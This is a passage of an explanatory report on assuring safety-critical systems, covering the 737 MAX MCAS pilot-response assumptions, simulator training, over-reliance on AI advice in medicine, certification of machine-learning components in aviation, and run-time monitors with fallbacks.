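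Analysts can partly correct for such differences by reweighting the results. If testers spent 10 percent of the time on rough ground but soldiers will spend 80 percent there, failures on rough ground should count for more. Reweighting raised the turret's share only to 23.9 percent, probably because no weighting can add failures that occur only when the vehicle is moving.

The National Research Council warns against relying on operational tests to find design faults, because these tests come late, when changes are expensive, and are too short to reveal wear. The Council recommends making developmental tests more realistic, for instance by lending early versions to ordinary units and not telling operators the sequence of events in advance.

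The Pentagon has been cutting its independent oversight of operational testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit. By September the office had recovered to 45 posts. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing or been cancelled. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

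Hegseth argues that people also die when weapons arrive late, so the department should accept more risk in procurement to reduce the risk in battle. That may be right for some weapons, but without operational tests nobody will know which ones. The GAO found no confirmed case of a fielded system with an undetected problem, although a smaller testing staff will also confirm fewer such cases. In another report, the GAO called for repeated rounds of testing with continuing input from users. The department fully accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations.

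### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the original version worked. If pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a single sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

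Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure condition. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden a design that let one faulty sensor trigger it.

The class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, from the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path, and would correct it at once. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

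Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a failure within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says this assumption helped get the failure classified as major. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". That November, one employee wrote to another that "the reaction time was long", in an email quoted by Fortune (2020).

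CBS News reported that the result appeared in six internal reports over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines. No rule required it to. According to AirInsight, four of the Boeing employees who knew were authorised to act for the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had passed the information on. A test pilot in an engineering simulator should respond faster than an airline crew on an ordinary flight, so even one such result was a strong reason to doubt the four-second assumption.

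In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Aviation Week reports that Boeing also gave MCAS more control over the stabiliser and did not redo its safety assessments. The NTSB, however, records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and did not change its classification. Both accounts can be true if Boeing repeated the pilots' evaluation but not the rest of the analysis.

Another weakness of the simulator tests was that Boeing moved the stabiliser as the software would, without simulating the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one clear problem to solve, rather than the several that crews later faced at once when the failure occurred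 in flight.

### Three flights with the same failure

Three airline crews encountered the failure. The first, a Lion Air crew in October 2018, realised that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down and switched off the stabiliser motor. When the captain switched it on again, the problem returned, so he switched it off, left it off for the rest of the flight, and the crew landed safely.

On the same aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, another crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

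On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

None of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded the way Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The agency saw the same problem in the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus, whose crew could not work out from a series of failure messages what had gone wrong.

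The pilots also lacked information. The manual did not mention MCAS, according to Good Morning America. In 2013 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed not to emphasise it as a "new function", because Boeing feared that doing so would mean more certification work and training. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. Business Jet Traveler reported that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet, and that Boeing did not disclose this.

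Boeing's classification relied on practically every crew recovering, but only one in three did. Some pilots argue that a well-trained crew should have coped, since one crew managed to. The NTSB also complained in 2022 that Ethiopia's final accident report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. That may be a fair criticism of the report, but it doesn't justify Boeing's classification.

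### Changes after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. Every pilot must train in a simulator before flying the MAX. A law passed the following month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

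The NTSB had also asked manufacturers to recheck their assumptions about pilots for all other US airliners, and the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. It wanted cockpits to show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together. The lack of testing methods dated back to at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found that nobody could estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

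Which pilots should take part in these tests is still partly unsettled. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), by GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, reports that regulators require a representative set of pilots but nobody had written detailed criteria for selecting them. Test pilots have seen many aircraft and know how to look for weaknesses, while airline pilots are the closest match to future users. GAMA recommends involving airline pilots while the design can still change, and varying their experience, language, previous aircraft and body size. Its advice is voluntary, and GAMA acknowledges that assembling such a group is expensive.

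### Training pilots

Training begins with a task analysis, which lists what operators must do, the cue for doing it, and how much time they have. Suppose the "no automatic brakes" warning for the invented brakes appears on approach. The pilots must notice it, check whether the runway is long enough, and brake with the pedals after touchdown. A computer lesson can teach what the warning means, but pilots need to practice braking on a wet runway in a simulator.

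The FAA grades full flight simulators from A to D, with D the strictest. Level A and B simulators must move in at least three ways, such as pitching, rolling and moving up and down. Level C and D simulators must move in all six possible ways, and level D adds realistic cockpit sounds and vibrations. In a higher-level simulator, an experienced pilot can complete all the training for a new aircraft type. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat.

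Airline pilots need a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft. All versions of the 737 share a type rating, so pilots of the older model could move to the MAX after a short computer course. Airlines also check their pilots regularly, every six months in Europe.

Airline pilots' checks traditionally repeated a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure at take-off. Evidence-based training instead uses accident reports, flight recordings and training results to choose what pilots practise, and instructors also assess general skills such as managing workload. European rules let airlines replace the traditional checks with evidence-based training.

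Two small experiments support moving away from a fixed set of scenarios. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an event came the way it does in training, but many were slow or inconsistent when the same event came unexpectedly. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots on control problems. Those who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise than those who had practised with predictable ones. Neither study shows how long the benefit lasts.

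### How many flight hours a simulator saves

The transfer effectiveness ratio measures how well simulator practice replaces practice in the aircraft:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (hours saved in the aircraft) / (hours spent in the simulator)

Suppose trainees normally need 20 hours in an aircraft to reach the required standard, but only 13 after 10 hours in a simulator. The ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours used is (20 − 13) / 10 = 0.7, so each simulator hour saves 42 minutes of flying on average. If an hour in the simulator costs a fifth as much as an hour in the aircraft, simulator training saves money at any ratio above 0.2.

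The benefit usually shrinks with practice. If another 10 simulator hours reduce the flying from 13 hours to 11, those 10 hours have a ratio of only 0.2 and save no money, although the ratio for all 20 hours still looks good at 9/20, or 0.45.

The ratio can't measure training for emergencies that are too dangerous to practise in an aircraft, because there are no flying hours to save. It can also be negative if trainees learn something in the simulator that they must later unlearn. In 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York after the co-pilot's repeated rudder movements broke off the tail fin, killing 265 people. The NTSB named the airline's upset-recovery training, which included simulator exercises, among the contributing factors. In 2019 Boeing had to correct the software of 737 MAX simulators because, according to press reports, it made the trim wheel too easy to turn by hand.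 The Ethiopian crew would have needed to turn that wheel by hand after switching off its motor.

### Planted cases

An airport X-ray screener may never see a real bomb in their career, so nobody can measure how well they detect one. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

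Airports deal with both problems by using software that inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button or lets the bag pass, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. The screener then sees the true picture and checks the bag properly. This gives screeners regular practice and produces a detection rate for each of them, though the rate takes a while to become precise.

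Screeners can learn to recognise the planted images in the library, so a high detection rate on those images doesn't guarantee that they would catch a clever smuggler. Inspectors also send people through security with real banned items. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got such items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered passenger searches as well as X-ray screening, so they measured more of the system than planted images do.

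The same method could test people who supervise automated advice. A hospital could show radiologists old images with known diagnoses, together with deliberately wrong advice, and count how often they follow the advice. The hospital would have to keep these test cases strictly separate from real patients' records.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time and very experienced ones 82 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent for the inexperienced and 46 percent for the very experienced, so even the experts were wrong more than half the time.

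Knowledge about AI may not be enough protection either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 14 percentage points lower. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial did not test whether they would have done even worse without it.

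Earlier laboratory experiments compared types of training. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching people about over-reliance made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to report. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of an automated aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more carefully than the others did, though still not completely. It seems that training can reduce over-reliance, especially if trainees see the automation fail, but no experiment has eliminated it.

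People can also lose the skill they need when the automation is off. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) before the centres introduced AI for other examinations, and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. But these experiments suggest that formal authority offers limited protection, because a person who trusts wrong advice will use that authority to approve it. An EASA paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (2026) similarly warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises regulators to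 ask whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in both normal and abnormal operations.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best way to find out whether people work well with a system is to test them together on the outcome that matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that did this for breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it highlighted suspicious areas for them.

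| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. They matter most here because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that condition.

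Radiologists using AI had 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The title is misleading because the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, from which the numbers of cancers can be estimated. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and about 82 and 93 more appeared before the next screening. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent comes mostly from these additional cancers, so it is weaker evidence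 of a benefit to patients than it appears. However, the improvement was in invasive cancers, which are more dangerous than those that have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial is compatible with the experiments on over-reliance, because the harm from following wrong advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. If readers responded to right and wrong suggestions as Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did, they would be correct 77 percent of the time when 95 percent of the suggestions were right, but only 62 percent of the time when 70 percent were. The results of a trial with real patients include the effect of whatever over-reliance occurs in practice.

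The result applies to one AI product in one region of Sweden, used by radiologists most of whom had considerable experience. It was published more than three years after the last woman enrolled, because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. A hospital that buys the product today will probably get a newer version than the one in the trial.

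## Assuring a machine-learning component, from data to aircraft computer

The Swedish trial tested a finished product together with its users. To approve part of an aircraft, an authority also needs evidence of how the developers built it. Much of the evidence that DO-178C requires loses its value when the component is a machine-learning model.

Traceability fails because no parameter of a neural network implements a particular requirement. Structural coverage also fails, because a single test can reach 100 percent (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

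The data also serve as part of the specification, because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every possible picture. The developers collect examples instead, and a wrongly labelled example is in effect a wrong requirement. If no example shows a runway under snow, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not notice.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, works on new data from its intended conditions and continues to work when its inputs are disturbed. The definition closely follows that of development assurance in ARP4754A, but replaces errors in requirements, design and implementation with errors in the learning process.

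### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. For machine learning, EASA and the industry's standards committee join two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained and verified model, and the second ends with that model running on the aircraft's computer.

1. Engineers define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the model has to work. They write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the model plus the data processing it needs.
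2. They collect data, check them, and keep the test data apart from the training data.
3. They train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on the test data.
5. They write an exact description of the model, with every operation and parameter but nothing about training.
6. Programmers implement this description under DO-178C.
7. Testers verify the result on the aircraft computer.

The team sets requirements for the data, such as how complete they must be and how many labels may be wrong, and then verifies that the data meet them. It also records how it got from the raw data to each version of the model, so that an investigator can trace a strange output back to its cause.

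The ODD partly makes up for the missing traces. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA calls the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that the input lay within the conditions for which they verified the model.

### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

Helicopters have no sensor to measure their own weight. Crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, fuel, passengers and cargo to get a deliberately pessimistic total. A more accurate figure would improve terrain warnings and help mechanics calculate how much life a part has left. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), Valot, Mechouche and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research laboratory ONERA describe a neural network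 that estimates the weight. They assume that the safety assessment has assigned the network to level C.

During take-off, the network receives 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. It uses these 350 numbers to calculate a single estimate of the aircraft's weight. The ODD consists of a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The engineers may set these limits tighter than the sensors' range where they have little data or the model performs poorly. Simple rules mark the estimate as invalid when an input falls outside its limits.

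Nobody knows a formula that gives the right weight for each combination of inputs, so the requirements set statistical limits on the model's estimates. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between estimated and true weight, must stay below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, or 300 kilograms for a ten-tonne helicopter. The model must also account for more than 80 percent of the variation in weight between take-offs. Without this limit, a model that always gave the fleet's average weight might pass if most flights carried similar loads.

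On 2,110 test samples held out from training, the model had a mean error of 1.9 percent and accounted for 84.9 percent of the variation.

Those figures could still be partly due to luck, so a further requirement is that, over the whole ODD, the true value of each measure must lie within 5 percent of the test value with 99 percent probability. This would allow a mean error of up to 3.15 percent. Valot and colleagues checked the requirement by bootstrapping. A program draws 2,110 errors at random from the 2,110 measured ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the means shows how much the result depends on the choice of samples. The upper bound on the mean error was below 2 percent. A cruder formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, gave a minimum of 1,811 samples, so the test set was large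 enough by that method too.

The bounds account only for random variation in drawing samples from one source. If many of the test take-offs came from the same few helicopters, the 2,110 samples contain less information than 2,110 independent samples would, and bootstrapping will not reveal this. The reference weights must also be accurate, which takes care because no aircraft carries a scale.

A mean can also hide large errors. If one estimate in 100 were wrong by 30 percent of the maximum weight and the rest by 1.6 percent, the mean error would still be 1.9 percent. If a terrain warning system uses a weight estimate that is much too low, it will overestimate how well the helicopter can climb. For that use, a limit on the size or frequency of large underestimates would be more relevant than the mean.

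### Proving that no value overflows

The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It processes the 25 moments in order and carries a set of memory values from each to the next. In the original design these values had no upper limit, so they could in principle grow too large for their data type, as the horizontal velocity did on Ariane 5.

Valot and colleagues therefore clamped them, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. A tool can then calculate the range of every intermediate result from the ranges of the inputs, much as an abstract interpreter does, and prove that nothing overflows for any permitted input. Clamping also avoids exponential functions, which take a lot of computing time. But it changes the model, so the developers may have to train it further to recover its accuracy.

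The ranges also depend on the parameters. The engineers require the parameters' combined size to stay below what it was before training, and they design the program to be safe for any parameters within that limit. The parameters are stored in a separate file with a checksum, which the computer verifies when it starts. The team can then retrain the model without changing the code, although the new model still needs approval.

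The evidence for numerical stability is weaker. The smallest possible change to the inputs must shift the output by less than a thousandth of its range. This requirement covers every input, but the engineers checked it only on samples and put a 99 percent bound on the result. Two of the number formats they tried, 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating point, passed.

### One compiler setting that changed the answers

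The test results come from running the model on the developers' computers. To apply them to the aircraft's computer, Valot and colleagues required the deployed model to give bit-for-bit identical output. Of the nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and settings they tried, eight matched the trained model on every test sample.

The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, whereas the combined instruction rounds only after subtracting and gives 0.0088. The combined instruction is more accurate, but its results differ from those of the model that the developers tested. A stricter compiler setting disabled the instruction, and the results matched again.

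Exact agreement is more than the accuracy requirement needs. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) works out how much difference each measure can tolerate. If no output on the aircraft differs from the trained model's by more than a certain amount, the mean error can't grow by more than that amount. The weight estimator has a margin of 1.1 percentage points, and rounding differences in 32-bit arithmetic are normally far smaller. Exact agreement takes effort, because the description must fix the number format, the order of every operation and the way the processor rounds. But it removes the need to calculate a separate margin for each requirement. The engineers compared outputs only for the test samples, so they haven't shown exact agreement for other inputs.

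### What the example leaves out

Valot and colleagues measured the model's running time against a limit of one millisecond, but did not establish the worst case. A full project would have to do so, allowing for delays from slow memory and competing cores.

They also left out the out-of-distribution detector, which is meant to guard against unfamiliar inputs. The limits on each parameter catch an altitude that is too high but miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as high engine power with hardly any climb. The planned detector would learn which combinations are normal from unlabelled data. This is unsupervised learning, which the draft industry standard does not cover, so the detector is harder to certify than the model it protects.

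The example is a research project on real avionics processors, and no authority has approved the estimator based on it. Valot and colleagues did not derive the 3 percent limit from a hazard, so a safety engineer could fairly ask why it isn't 2 or 5 percent.

### From a hazard to a threshold for the model

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a derivation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera supplies pictures, a neural network looks for the sign in each one, and a simple rule combines the results. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree divides this limit among the parts of the system, allowing the learned constituent 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi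 operations.

The network has time to examine 12 pictures before the aircraft must start to brake. The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a missed sign is the binomial sum

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

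where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12.

| Miss rate per picture | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 (the limit) |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |

Pai requires the network to miss no more than 10 percent of pictures, which is a quarter of the miss rate these assumptions allow.

The margin also determines how many test pictures the developers need. Pai wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is half the distance between 10 and 12.4 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives the number as ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or about 26,400 independent pictures.

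Successive pictures of one sign are not independent. If fog or low sun hides the sign in the first picture, it probably hides it in the next eleven. In the extreme case, the component detects the sign in all 12 pictures or in none, so a 10 percent miss rate per picture becomes a 10 percent chance of missing the sign, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false but defends it as a way to set requirements, provided the developers verify those requirements on real sequences of pictures.

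The derivation depends heavily on that condition. If it doesn't hold, a network can meet the 10 percent requirement and still miss far too many signs, so the developers have to test complete approaches as well. By the zero-failure rule, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to have 95 percent confidence that the system meets the limit. The derivation also ignores false alarms. Pai plans to account for them, which would make the requirements stricter.

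### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA has to write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to maintain the current level of safety.

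The proposal covers two of EASA's three main AI levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act by itself while a person oversees it. These levels describe how the person and the system share authority, and are separate from the development assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if its advice is wrong, so each system gets a grade on both scales. The proposal rules out models that keep learning in operation.

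*EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. The weight estimator's missing detector would therefore fall under EASA's rules before any industry standard covers how to comply.

The specifications are general, and a second proposal is to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected date for this proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

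Meanwhile, applicants work from EASA's concept paper, which is guidance, not law. EASA published Issue 02, which covers Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. It proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

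Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects that EASA sets objectives without any guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. The weight estimator's engineers, for example, had to decide for themselves how to define "generalisation" numerically.

EASA can already approve individual products through special conditions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. When EASA summarised its work on AI for other regulators in September 2026, it mentioned no such approval.

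Britain is taking a similar approach. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning and draws on EASA's framework. For military aircraft, MAA (2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined operational design domain (ODD).

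### The draft industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the counterpart of DO-178C for machine learning. The document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It describes the first V of the W-shaped process and the handover to the second V, where DO-178C applies unchanged.

The standard's first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, and it goes no higher than level C. Information security and human factors are outside its scope, according to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked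 use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027, so the first applicants will not have them.

The delay matters more in Europe, because EASA wants to refer to the standard in its new rules.

### The FAA's position

The FAA has issued no general rules for machine learning. It prefers to learn from individual projects and settles new questions in an issue paper, which records what the agency and one applicant have agreed. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed, from "learning" models, which change in operation, and the first approvals are for fixed models only.

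Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, wanted to replace a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins documented the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance. Being a small part of a larger system did not reduce the requirements on the network.

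The FAA has doubts about ED-324 because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The agency would like applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

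The FAA's demand is reasonable, but odd given that the agency has relied on process evidence for conventional software for decades. The weight estimator's error is easy to measure, whereas nobody can directly measure whether DO-178C has made a program safe enough. But the measurement is only as good as the test data, and evidence about that data comes from the development process. In practice, the difference between the two approaches may be small, since the weight estimator's engineers followed ED-324 and still produced most of what the FAA wants.

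A lasting difference between the two authorities would be expensive, because manufacturers normally expect one set of evidence to satisfy both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that having to certify twice could make the technology uneconomic. All three work for companies that want approval, but the concern is plausible for a modest function such as one that deals with cruising altitude.

### Cars and medical devices

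Car makers already have a published document, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, which ONR's *Characterisation of AI* lists among the current international standards. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most by comparison with a device already on the market.

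| | Aviation | Cars | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft | ISO/PAS 8800 | FDA guidance |
| Main evidence | Learning assurance, then DO-178C | A reasoned argument that the AI component is safe enough, with evidence about data and performance | Performance on patients whose data the developers did not use for training |
| Highest criticality | Level C | No fixed ceiling | No fixed ceiling, but stricter review for riskier devices |

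### Whether level C is the right ceiling

At level C, a learned component can cause at most a major failure condition, which reduces safety margins but does not normally kill anyone. EASA excludes levels A and B because operational experience with machine learning is short and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The committee describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

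The statistics justify caution even below level C. If none of the 2,110 test take-offs had produced a dangerous estimate, that would show a rate below about 1 in 700 take-offs, whereas the limit for a major failure condition is 1 in 100,000 flight hours. Other things usually have to go wrong before a bad estimate causes harm, so the model itself may be allowed a much higher failure rate, but no ordinary test set comes near demonstrating level B's limit of 1 in 10 million. The ceiling therefore limits the damage if the evidence turns out to be misleading, and doesn't imply that the evidence is sufficient up to that level.

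Critics of the ceiling can point to driverless cars, in which learned components already make decisions that could kill. Waymo's cars have a much better safety record than human drivers, but their crash rate would be unacceptable in an airliner. At an average of 25 miles per hour, they are involved in about one crash with injuries every 60,000 hours, including crashes that others caused.

A better argument is that a strict limit can lead to deaths. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope for systems that detect obstacles in poor visibility and find casualties after a disaster. Many of these would fit under level C, because the crew would lose only an extra warning if they failed. For the rest, by mefby's account, Proposed Issue 03 could allow the required level to be lowered by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.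 A function that would otherwise need level B might then qualify at level C. The idea is attractive, but the applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system has much of a service record.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would prefer tighter rules. Halldale quotes it as saying that any "black box" whose decision-making nobody can follow is unsuitable for use on board, and that AI should meet the same standards as every other system. Applied literally, this position would exclude most neural networks at any level.

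The level C ceiling applies equally to all models, although the evidence for them differs a great deal. The ceiling is hard to dispute for a network that interprets camera pictures, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every input. But when a small network imitates a known algorithm, as the one from Collins does, engineers can compare it with the original at as many points as they like. For some networks of this kind, including ones for collision avoidance, they can also prove properties over whole ranges of inputs. If the committee raises the ceiling in a later issue, it would be sensible to start with networks like these.

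## Limiting what a learned component can do wrong

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned component is always right can limit the harm it does when it is wrong. A simpler component, which they can assure by ordinary methods, checks whether the learned component's output is safe, and a fallback takes over whenever the output fails the check. The learned component can then have a lower assurance level, because the safety argument depends mostly on the check and the fallback.

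### A controller, a monitor and a fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted controller. The untrusted controller here was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network, because the mechanism does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions.

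The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it in unmanned aircraft. The system runs through the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
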